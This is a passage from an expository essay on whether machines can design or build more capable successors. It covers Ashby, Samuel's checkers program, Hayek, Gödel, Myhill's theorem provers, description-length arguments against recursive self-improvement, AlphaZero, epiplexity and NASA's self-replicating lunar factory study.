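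The designer still has to supply a test that picks out what people want. This is easy in chess, because the rules determine who has won. Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on social problems, and his sample goal was a society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine could design a society that met all three conditions but that nobody would choose to live in.

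Ashby also considered how long the machine's search would take. He imagined a problem with a thousand components, each of which could take a hundred values. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, and no conceivable increase in speed would help. If the machine could settle each component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which at one a second takes a little over a day. He thought most real problems lay somewhere between these extremes, because their parts are partly independent and past experience rules out many possibilities. So the time a machine needs to outdo its designer depends heavily on the structure of the problem. Nothing in Ashby's calculation makes that time jump when the machine reaches its designer's level.

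### A program that beat its author at checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, supplied the first practical case in 1959. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that a program could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to become a better player than the person who wrote it. Nobody could have given the program a list of correct moves, because following every line of play to the end would, by Samuel's estimate, take 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second.

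The program looked ahead at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately, and further when captures were possible. It scored the resulting positions by adding up features such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the best move for itself and that its opponent would choose the worst for it.

Samuel's program learned in two ways: it stored positions with their scores, and it adjusted its weights and choice of features based on experience. Storing scores increased the effective depth of its search. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead and reaches a stored position whose score already rests on a three-move search. The score it gives the current position then in effect rests on six moves. If it stores that score and a three-move search in a later game reaches the same position, the effective depth rises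 to nine.

Samuel gave the program the rules, a list of features that might matter, and what he called a sense of direction. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and he didn't tell the program how much each feature counted or even whether it was good or bad. He supplied the sense of direction by shrinking a score slightly each time the program carried it back a move, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. Without it, a program with a winning position could keep moving indefinitely without finishing the game, since every path still led to a win. Several of Samuel's early attempts to make a program learn had failed for this reason.

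He also fixed the sign of the most important feature, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. With the opposite sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only make it better at that. So the program could outdo its author at the game, but it depended completely on him for the goal.

Samuel deliberately gave the program no standard openings or other expert advice, though it could follow recorded games by good players. It could also play against itself, which he found especially useful early on. In self-play, the program gets no outside information about good checkers. It uses the rules and features Samuel supplied to work out consequences he had never had time to explore. Turing said people overlook this kind of gain, which means that a machine can surpass its designer at a task even without new information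 from the world.

The program surpassed its designer but not the world champion, W. F. Hellman, who won all four games against it in a 1965 match by mail.

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran experiments in 1959 and 1960 that were closer to Ashby's scheme, on the same model of computer that Samuel used. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that Barricelli had already evolved patterns of numbers that copied themselves along a strip of computer memory. In the new experiments, when two patterns tried to copy themselves into the same place, they played a simple game called Tac Tix for it, with part of each pattern serving as its strategy. In several runs, the share of patterns that played with any skill rose over the generations. But the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and stopped its host from improving further. Barricelli wrote none of the strategies, but he did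 write the code that turned numbers into moves, and that code could not evolve.

### Hayek on explaining an equal

A defender of the degeneracy claim can grant that a machine plays checkers well, because that is a narrow ability. The economist Friedrich Hayek made an argument that applies to whole minds in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology. He claimed that any apparatus that classifies things must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. He considered explaining a kind of classifying, in which the brain forms a model of the thing it explains. It follows that no brain can fully explain anything as complex as itself, including itself.

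The reasoning is strong. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 possible kinds, and an apparatus that tells them all apart needs 1,024 different responses. Each object it classifies belongs to only one kind, so the apparatus has to allow for far more possibilities than any one object presents. If designing a mind required first having a complete explanation of it, neither people nor machines could ever design their equal, and the degeneracy claim would hold for design.

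The example also shows that "more complex" must be defined carefully. Ten detectors, each with its own lamp, can give all 1,024 responses, so the apparatus needs far fewer than 1,024 parts. Hayek's conclusion is more plausible when applied to full explanation than to the number of parts, because a brain that held a complete model of itself would also have to model that model.

But Hayek's claim is about explaining, and building something doesn't require a full explanation of it. Hayek himself separated an "explanation of the principle", which covers what all clocks have in common, from an explanation of the detail, which covers one particular clock. A clockmaker can build a clock from the principle, he wrote, without being able to predict exactly how fast it will run or where its hands will be at a given moment. Explanations of detail also come in degrees, so someone without a full explanation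 can still know a great deal.

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the future of technology, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem took the point much further. He proposed treating an intelligence amplifier as a "black box", a device that people use without knowing how it works. He argued that a system of any complexity can come about without prior designs or calculations, because human beings are such systems. Evolution produced brains without understanding anything. Lem wrote that its language "constructs philosophers", while human language constructs only philosophies. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes the main passages.

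Lem's reply works against Hayek's claim, since people can grow what they cannot explain. But "any complexity" goes beyond the evidence. Brains show that unplanned processes can reach the complexity of brains, and that took a very long time. Lem also expected more because he thought evolution had settled on human intelligence by selecting for a fairly small number of traits, so he saw no reason to think people were the most intelligent beings possible. He cited the perceptron as an artificial method. It was an early machine with randomly connected artificial nerve cells that learned to recognise simple shapes such as letters and digits.

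Hayek's limit still matters to anyone who grows a machine this way. Turing's teacher can examine the pupil and predict some of what it will do, but if Hayek is right, the teacher can never fully explain a pupil at least as complex as the teacher.

### Gödel on where an organism's complexity comes from

Lem's argument assumes that blind processes produced brains. Kurt Gödel doubted that physical laws could account for this. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded Gödel's views in conversation, Gödel considered mechanism in biology a prejudice of the time. He expected a mathematical theorem to settle the matter by showing that the laws of physics, starting from randomly scattered particles, are about as unlikely to form a human body in geological time as the atmosphere is to separate by chance into its component gases (quoted in Sullins 1997, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Artificial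 Life*).

Wang also recorded a more general principle of Gödel's, that the complexity of a living body must already be present in the material it comes from or in the laws that govern its formation. Like Descartes's rule about causes, this principle excludes very little if "the material" can include the whole environment and its history. Ashby could accept that version, since he also said the extra design comes from somewhere. The principle needs an argument if it means that the first living things or their immediate surroundings must have contained something as complex as a human body.

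Gödel's comparison with the atmosphere would be apt if a body had to assemble itself in one step. Ashby calculated that his thousand-part problem is hopeless if every part must come right at once, but takes about a day if the parts can come right separately. Evolution keeps partial successes and builds on them, although the parts of an organism are far from independent. Whether geological time was long enough therefore depends on how the search worked. Gödel predicted a theorem that would answer this question, but he did not prove one.

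### Descendants that prove ever more theorems

In 1964 the logician John Myhill used Gödel's mathematics to prove that an idealised machine can, without any outside information, start a line of descendants in which each one proves more theorems than its parent.

To see how, start with a theory T₀, which is a set of axioms about whole numbers together with rules of proof. The axioms must be true, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Because proofs can serve as numbers in a code, "T₀ is consistent" is itself a statement about whole numbers. Gödel had shown in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the missing statement as a new axiom gives a stronger theory:

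T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₁ proves everything that T₀ proves and at least one more statement. But T₁ cannot prove its own consistency either, so the same step leads to T₂, then T₃, and so on without end. The axioms have to be true because some consistent theories with false axioms become contradictory when one adds the statement that they are consistent.

A machine M₀ can print the theorems of T₀ and also build a machine M₁, which prints the theorems of T₁ and builds M₂. None of the machines needs any insight to do this, because a fixed routine reads the parent's axioms, writes out the statement that they are consistent, and adds that statement to the child's axioms. Each parent passes the routine on to its child, much as von Neumann's constructor passes on its tape.

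If capability means the set of theorems a machine can prove, given unlimited time and storage, both objections fail here, because every child is more capable than its parent and takes only a finite amount of extra work to build. According to Sullins, Gödel realised that his incompleteness theorems alone do not show that machines can't match minds, although people have often used them to argue this.

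The growth has a strict limit, however, because the first machine already determines the whole series. Anyone who has M₀ and the number *n* can work out M*ₙ*. Specifying the millionth descendant takes only about 20 more binary digits than specifying the first machine. A short program could turn M₀ into a single machine that prints every theorem any of its descendants will prove. The result guarantees a longer list of theorems, but not that the new ones are interesting.

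Each machine also has to build its child without proof that the child's axioms are consistent. M₀ cannot prove that T₁ is consistent, because T₁ contains all of T₀, so the proof would also show that T₀ is consistent, which M₀ cannot prove. A machine required to prove its child's axioms consistent before building it could never build one. If the ancestor's axioms contain a contradiction, all its descendants inherit it.

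### Machines that inspect themselves

All these builders start with a description or program they were given. Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, designed an abstract machine that starts without a description of itself and reproduces by inspecting its own structure to get one. Laing presented the machine as a counterexample to von Neumann's conjecture about machines without a tape.

Laing also confirmed Burks's conjecture that a machine can obtain a complete description of its own structure and store, in just one part of itself, enough information to recover that description. This is possible even though the 10-by-10 machine's description needed at least 212 cells, because the stored information can be much shorter than the description itself. For instance, a full list of a thousand identical parts in a row has a thousand entries, but "a thousand of these" gives the same information.

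So a machine can hold a full description of its own structure, though not necessarily of its behaviour. This is another limit to Hayek's claim.

Self-inspection also changes what a machine can pass on. Suppose Samuel's program ran on a machine that reproduced from a tape made before its first game. Its offspring would start without anything the program had learned. If the machine instead reproduced by inspecting itself, including its memory, its offspring would inherit all of that learning, along with any damage to the machine.

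## 1965 to 2026: what information theory lets a machine produce

A row of a thousand identical parts has a long parts list but a short description. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description. Under that measure, one version of the degeneracy claim is a theorem, and several writers have used the theorem to argue that machines cannot improve themselves.

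### The ceiling on description length

Choose a programming language, and write every object as a string of binary digits, or bits. The description length K(x) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops, without any input:

K(x) = min { |p| : *p* prints *x* and stops }

Here |p| is the number of bits in the program *p*. The definition depends on the programming language, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen note in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). But Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) why the choice of language matters little for long strings. Adding a Java-to-LISP translator turns a Java program into a LISP program. The translator has a fixed length, so K differs between the two languages by at most a constant, whatever *x* is.

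The first million binary digits of pi have a very small K, because a short program can calculate them. Making the program stop after a million digits adds only about 30 bits. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the K of the resulting sequence is almost certainly close to a million bits.

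The ceiling follows almost at once. Suppose a program *p* prints *x*. If *p* is in the chosen language, it is one of the programs that compete to be the shortest, so K(x) can't be greater than |p|. If *p* is in another language, add a translator of length *c*:

K(x) ≤ |p| + c

A long program may have a short description of its own, so there is a tighter version. Take the shortest program that prints *p*, and add a fixed instruction to run the result. Together they print *x*, which gives

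K(x) ≤ K(p) + c

A program that gets no input can't print anything whose description length exceeds its own by more than a constant. The degeneracy claim is true in this form, which still allows a machine to produce something as complex as itself.

One way to see this is to carry out the following instruction:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

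The result is the same instruction, including its quotation. The instruction uses the quoted text in two ways, much as von Neumann's constructor uses its tape. Programmers have written self-printing programs in many languages, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that every general-purpose language has one.

A machine can also slowly produce output more complex than itself. A very short program that counts upwards from 1 forever will eventually reach numbers with a greater description length than its own. This doesn't break the theorem, because the program never stops. To specify the number it has reached at a given moment, one must also state the time, which takes roughly the logarithm of the number of steps in bits. After a billion steps, the counter can be about 40 bits above its starting complexity. At a billion steps a second since the Big Bang, it would have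 gained only about a hundred bits.

Randomness removes the limit. A program of a few lines that tosses a coin for long enough will almost always print something more complex than itself. A camera has the same effect, because the picture adds bits that were not in the program. The theorem therefore applies only to closed systems that follow fixed rules. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Complexity and Intelligence* with a simulated tournament among 10⁴⁴ evolving organisms. However intricate the winner looks, it is no more complex in this sense than the program that specifies the tournament. If someone outside the simulation made a few million random changes, the description length would rise sharply. Changes that followed a simple rule would add very little, because stating the rule would describe them all.

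### Information about something else

Coin tosses add complexity, but they don't tell a machine anything about the world. A more serious objection is that no amount of processing can add information about a particular subject. In ordinary probability theory this is the data processing inequality. Let W be the thing one wants to know, X the evidence, and Y whatever a machine computes from the evidence. Then

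I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds on condition that Y depends on W only through X. The machine may use random numbers, but they must have no connection with W.

For example, suppose the police are looking for one of 1,024 cars, all equally likely, and a blurred photograph narrows the choice to eight. The photograph has supplied seven of the ten bits they need. No sharpening software can supply more than seven bits on average from the photograph alone. If the software can also look up which of the eight cars were in town that night, it may do better, because its output no longer depends only on the photograph.

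Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, proved a similar law for individual strings, without averaging over probabilities. He defined the information that *x* and *y* share as the saving from describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

If a program computes *f(x)* from *x*, then *f(x)* contains at most a constant amount more information about *y* than *x* does. Grünwald and Vitányi show that this constant depends on the description length of *f*. It has to, because a program that already contains *y* can print it. Random processing can gain information about *y* by luck, but each additional bit roughly halves the chance.

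Levin's law requires processing that a computer could carry out, with or without coin tosses. The law also has a version for infinite sequences, but according to *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019), that version can fail when the processing produces only a finite output.

These laws do limit what a machine can learn by building a better machine. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, an AI that has no evidence about the result cannot build a successor that can reliably identify the result.

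Levin also used his law to strengthen Gödel's theorem. Gödel had shown that no program can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, Levin proved that a machine also has no real chance of finding such a set by guessing, although coin tosses do get round some other impossibility results. Myhill's line of ever stronger theorem provers therefore has no real chance of reaching a complete set of axioms, even with random guesses.

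That limit may apply to people too. Levin postulated that no physical process yields much information about a mathematical object of this kind. His example of a physical product was the library of all mathematical publications. If he was right, human mathematicians face the same limit as machines, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop improving at the level of the people who build them.

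If the evidence already determines the answer to a question, the laws of information theory allow a machine to find it. The machine may lack only the time to work it out, as with the best moves in chess, which follow from the rules but take too long to compute.

### AlphaZero and the cost of computing

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained a program, AlphaZero, to play chess, shogi and Go without showing it any human games. AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. The weights start out random. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations, and then adjusts the weights so that the network's suggestions better match the moves the search selected and its estimates better match the results of the games. After many rounds, AlphaZero played better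 than any human.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a puzzle. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, while the finished network takes up megabytes and is highly skilled. Yet by the theorem, the network contains hardly any more information than the code that produced it.

Suppose the code, including the rules, takes a million bits and the finished weights take 400 million. The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a short number (the seed, here 64 bits) into a long series of digits that look random. Anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the training and get the same weights, so the weights' description length is at most 1,000,064 bits plus a constant, about a four-hundredth of their apparent size.

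A network of the same size with weights set by coin tosses almost certainly has a description length close to 400 million bits. Description length therefore ranks it far above a champion, even though it plays terribly.

A training run spread over many chips may be hard to repeat exactly, because small differences in timing can change the result. A complete description of the network would have to record these differences, which could make it much longer, but the extra length would have little to do with how well the network plays.

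Nobody can find the exact description length of such a network either. A short program that produces it gives only an upper limit. Chaitin proved that any given set of axioms has a complexity threshold, and that the axioms cannot prove any particular string exceeds it, even though nearly all strings do. Finzi and colleagues put the threshold at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, far below the size of a modern AI model.

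Description length does not measure how long the shortest program takes to run. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of running time called logical depth. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps that the shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. The definition allows a few extra bits because a slightly longer program may run much faster than the shortest one.

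A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow. A short program prints the zeros quickly, and the shortest description of the tosses is a list of them, which is also quick to print. AlphaZero's weights appear to be deep, because the only known short description of them is the training run, which took thousands of hours on specialised chips. Nobody has proved that there is no short program that produces them quickly.

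Bennett also proved that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, a result called the slow-growth law. Suppose *x* is shallow and a program *q* quickly turns it into *y*. Producing *x* and then running *q* is a fast way to get *y*. If *y* is nevertheless deep, a much shorter and slower program must also print it, so the fast method contains unnecessary bits. If someone picks *q* by tossing coins, the chance that it contains *s* unnecessary bits is about one in 2ˢ.

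So a closed machine can increase depth if it runs long enough, and even a short, shallow program can produce something very deep. The running time is finite for any given depth, and it does not jump when the product becomes as deep as the builder. Neither the degeneracy claim nor the unbounded-cost argument holds when complexity is measured by depth.

But depth measures usefulness no better than description length does. A program that scrambles a number a trillion times may well produce a deep but useless string.

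### Arguments against self-improving programs

The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes an argument by a Twitter user, @atroyn, that description length makes recursive self-improvement impossible. The argument defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must have a greater description length. To improve itself, a program would have to print one with a greater description length than its own, which the theorem rules out.

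The second step is wrong because a good predictor can be simpler than a bad one. A full description of a bad predictor has to include its particular errors. One reader of *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* suggested comparing two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and more accurate.

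The argument works better if the first program is already the shortest that can predict as well as it does, because any better predictor must then be at least as long. But a program that people wrote is very unlikely to be the shortest possible, and so are its early successors.

Another reader compared AlphaZero after one game against itself with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The two have almost the same description length, since their code differs only in the number of games to play. Someone who wants a good game of Go today would still much prefer the second. The same reader listed improvements that need no new information, such as making the code run faster or running a million copies that work together. An AI could also draw new conclusions from facts it already has.

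Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a related argument by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting counts as part of its solution, and the original could solve the problem after all. This is correct if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, by any means". By that standard, AlphaZero's code could already play at champion level before any training. The argument therefore excludes improvement only by ignoring when the ability becomes available.

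The programmer Matt Mahoney made the most careful attempt to apply the theorem to recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, he listed arguments on both sides. One argument against was that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. One in favour was that evolution had used about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn about 10⁹ bits. The two are compatible, because a brain gets the rest of its information from its senses.

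Mahoney then wrote a formal definition of self-improvement, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function that scores every output, and a program has that goal if its score never falls and keeps rising as it gets more time. One program improves on another if it does better at the same goal. A self-improving program P₁ outputs an improved program P₂ when it receives a special input, P₂ outputs P₃ in the same way, and so on without end.

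From this Mahoney proved that description length grows at most with the logarithm of the number of generations. As with Myhill's theorem provers, P₁ and the number *n* are enough to determine P*ₙ*:

K(P*ₙ*) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + c

Apart from the constant, the thousandth program can be only about 17 bits more complex than the first, and the billionth about 40. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. That is right for facts that P₁ had no evidence about, but it doesn't follow that skill could improve only slightly. Saving AlphaZero's network after every round of training would produce a long series of increasingly strong players, all within the bound.

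The definition also admits trivial cases. If the goal is to print large numbers, a program qualifies when each successor prints a number one higher than its parent's. Mahoney called his example program "rather trivial". In *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), a reader of the list objected that a program that rewrites itself is not really different from one that changes its data. Mahoney agreed, and conceded that by his definition a self-improving program was no different from any program whose results improve with more running time.

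He deliberately excluded outside information from the definition, so machine learning, education and evolution did not count. This exclusion makes his theorem possible, but the theorem therefore doesn't cover a system that learns from data or experiments.

### Closed systems that do mathematics

*Complexity and Intelligence* deals with a harder version of the objection, based on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can decide this for all programs. A related proof shows that a program that can decide it for every program up to a certain size must have a description length of at least roughly that size. The objection is that a machine would therefore have to raise its description length to become a better mathematician, which a closed machine can't do.

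Yudkowsky replied that this confuses an upper bound with typical performance. A program with a greater description length isn't necessarily better at the halting problem, since adding random bits also increases description length. Real programs are also far below the bound. He wrote that he would be astonished to see a 500-state Turing machine that solved the halting problem for every machine with up to 50 states. A closed system could therefore improve enormously before it reached this limit.

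Shane Legg proved in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that very simple predictors can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about a sequence of a million coin tosses followed only by zeros. But every predictor fails on some sequence. A reader of the LessWrong post added that a program that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity must itself be very complex. A therefore short program can't master every problem up to a high complexity, but most useful skills don't require that.

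Yudkowsky also imagined a 400-bit program running on a computer with unlimited memory. The program simulates a universe in which life evolves, spreads across galaxies and does mathematics for trillions of years. The whole universe has a description length of only 400 bits. Describing a single human being takes far more bits, because the description has to single out one particular brain from all the possible ones. The simulated civilisation would still be much better at mathematics than that person.

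Nobody can run such a program, and Yudkowsky allowed that a closed AI on a laptop might be far more limited. The example shows only that a small description length doesn't rule out great ability. He also expected that even his civilisation could not find the Busy Beaver number for 100 states, which is the largest output that any Turing machine with 100 states can produce before it stops. Busy Beaver numbers grow faster than any function a program can compute.

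### Conservation of information and intelligent design

The mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks developed a different argument about searches. Both men support intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. They compare a blind search, which succeeds with probability *p*, with a better one that succeeds with probability *q*. They assign the better search log₂(*q*/*p*) bits of "active information" and argue that finding such a search requires at least as much information as it provides.

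Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and a searcher may open only one. A blind search succeeds once in 1,024 tries. A search that succeeds half the time is 512 times as likely to find the prize, so it has nine bits of active information. On average, all possible ways of choosing a box, including those that favour the wrong boxes, do no better than blind search. If more than one in 512 of them succeeded at least half the time, the average would exceed 1 in 1,024. A search picked at random therefore has at most a 1-in-512 chance of being that good, which also corresponds to nine bits.

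The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that all searches are equally likely at the outset. Critics such as the biologist Joe Felsenstein reply that they aren't in nature, because under ordinary physical laws a small change to an organism usually has a small effect. The neighbours of a good design are therefore often good too, and selection can use that regularity without anyone having chosen a special search.

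Ashby could have accepted much of this accounting of information, since he also held that an intelligence amplifier draws on information from elsewhere. The argument supports design only if one adds the premise that the regularity of nature must come from a mind. A machine can use that regularity whether or not the premise is true.

Eric Holloway, a computer engineer who has published with Marks, applied similar reasoning to invention in Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?*. In his fable, an inventor sells a king a machine that will keep inventing forever. The king's adviser supposes that the machine's shortest recipe has 100 lines. After a thousand inventions, each containing something the others lack, the shortest recipe for all of them together must have at least 1,000 lines. But the 100-line machine produced them all, which is a contradiction.

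Holloway's contradiction arises only if "new" means that no short recipe could produce the inventions together. The first thousand prime numbers fail that test because a few lines of code can list them, even though each prime is different from those before it and none is a product of earlier ones. A closed machine can't keep producing novelty in that sense, but few people who want inventions would insist on it. The ceiling also doesn't apply to the machine in the fable, because that machine uses random numbers.

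Holloway concluded that computers only "regurgitate", and that the human mind therefore cannot be a computer program. But people aren't closed systems. They take in an enormous amount of information through their senses, as a machine can through a camera or a laboratory. Holloway also thought his result explained why AI systems were useful only for narrow problems, but later systems have been useful for broader ones. Finzi and colleagues cite work in which training on text helped with robot control, formal proofs and forecasting.

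Holloway's Mind Matters article *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* bases a similar conclusion on the data processing inequality. Holloway argued that AI algorithms can only reduce the information in the data they process, so further progress depends on more data and faster processors, and processors will eventually reach physical limits. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose information about the original data, an effect researchers call model collapse. But AlphaZero, like Samuel's checkers program in self-play, improved without any outside data. Computing does have physical limits, but Holloway's argument doesn't show that they lie at the level of the people or machines doing the designing.

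### What a limited observer can learn

All these puzzles come from measuring information as it would appear to someone with unlimited time, who could repeat AlphaZero's training at no cost. Finzi and colleagues give the observer a time limit, T. The observer looks for a program P that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to each possible version of the data X. The best program, P*, is the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

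|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For P*, the first term is the data's "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

Computation can create apparent information. For example, a pseudo-random generator can turn 256 bits into a million, but the result can still be described in a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer with realistic time limits sees nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

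Computation can also create learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for this, so eight bits can specify any one of them. The researchers trained language models to predict how a random starting row would look after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned to predict the result almost at once because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, however long they trained. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a large amount of structure.

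| Data | Description length | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very small | Almost none | Almost none |
| A million coin tosses | About a million bits | About a million bits | Almost none |
| A million bits from a secure generator | Small | Nearly a million bits | Almost none |
| Results of rule 54, given the starting rows | Very small | Moderate | Large |

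In a further test, some models could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With enough computing power, these models suddenly became the better choice, and the measured structure dropped sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it 48 times. Models with less computing power couldn't do this, so they had to learn how patterns such as moving "gliders" behave and collide, and ended up with a longer program than the one that had generated the data.

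This suggests that the degeneracy claim fails for epiplexity. An equivalent of the old ceiling would prevent the structure in a program's output from ever exceeding the program's length by more than a constant, even for an observer with more time than the program used. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no such ceiling, but they have not proved it. They did prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data with ever higher epiplexity exists. However, the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, far less than their measurements suggest for real data.

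Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how neural networks learn. Their simpler method adds up how far a network's prediction error stays above its final level during training. They acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. It often gives a figure several times higher than their more careful method, though the two mostly agree on which data has more structure.

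Epiplexity also has some connection with skill. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess records that gave the moves and then the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that had to do so absorbed more structure. After further training, they were no better than the others at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee ability at any particular task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

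How much there is to learn also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises, which can teach a model about risk as long as the model has to discover the patterns itself. If the model receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse. But the code replaces learning only for someone who has time to run it. A person with AlphaZero's code and no computer to train it on still doesn't have a trained player.

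## 1980 to 2026: physical replicators and what they need from outside

AlphaZero's code needs a computer, and von Neumann's machine needs finished parts. A factory on the Moon would have only soil and sunlight, so the NASA team had to work out how much of itself the factory could make from them.

### A factory that starts as a seed

One of the team's 1980 designs, described in the *Feasibility* chapter of its study, is a 100-ton "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots dig up the soil around it, a chemical plant separates the soil into elements, and other machines make the elements into parts and the parts into more machines. A roof of solar cells powers the system. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce its own mass in new machinery every year. If the new machinery did the same, ten doublings would turn one seed into 1,024.

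The team chose 100 tons before working out the details. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some equipment was hard to shrink. The smallest practical acid plant for processing soil, for example, weighed about a ton. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem, and the total came to between 63 and 146 tons. This makes 100 tons plausible, but the team called its numbers crude, and nobody had designed most of the machines. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before it began to replicate.

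The team estimated that a description of the whole seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap memory card today, but nobody has written the description.

### Closure and its last few per cent

A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it supplies for itself. A system has matter closure if it can make every material and part it contains, energy closure if it can produce enough energy in the right form, and information closure if it can control every step of the work. A fully closed factory still takes in soil and sunlight, but it collects them without help.

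Matter closure could fail through an endless regress, because every part needs a machine to make it, and that machine's own parts may need further machines. The team's test was the average number of new parts that each part adds to the factory's list. The arithmetic is like that of Turing's chain of ideas. A list that starts with 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if each part adds half a new part, and to 10,000 if each adds 0.9. If the average is one or more, the list never ends and no factory can be complete.

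Two NASA engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, argued that the list must end because the world's machines contain a limited number of kinds of parts, many of them shared, and a limited number of operations makes them all. Their argument is correct, but the complete factory could still be as large as the world's industry. The team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

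The team also calculated how much soil a factory would have to process, assuming that a plant can extract 93% of each element in the soil. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so if half the factory's mass were iron, each kilogram of factory would need about 4 kilograms of soil for its iron. If another 1% were carbon, the carbon would need about 103 kilograms of soil, roughly 25 times as much, because the soil contains only 104 parts per million of carbon.

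Using three more realistic lists of ingredients, the team found that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would give more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for their own design, which used 18 elements, and 1,631 and 2,984 kilograms for lists of 28 and 84 elements based on what American industry consumed. Over most of its length, the curve of soil needed against closure looks like the one in the unbounded-cost argument, but the amount of soil is finite at 100%. A design that uses fewer and more common elements needs far less soil for full closure.

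Earlier studies had estimated that factories in space could reach 90 to 96% closure, though those factories did not have to copy themselves. The NASA team thought it might be cheaper to stop at that level and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Having to import even a few per cent of its mass can change a factory's growth from exponential to linear. Suppose a factory starts at 100 tons and can double every year, while rockets can bring at most 40 tons of parts a year. If 4% of each new ton must come from Earth, that is enough for 1,000 tons of new factory a year. The factory doubles for four years, to 1,600 tons. The next doubling would need 64 tons of imports, so from then on it can add only 1,000 tons a year. The table gives the results for other import shares, assuming nobody stockpiles parts in the early years.

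| Share imported | Most the factory can add in a year | Mass after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 tons | 3,600 tons |
| 4% | 1,000 tons | 7,600 tons |
| 1% | 4,000 tons | 22,400 tons |
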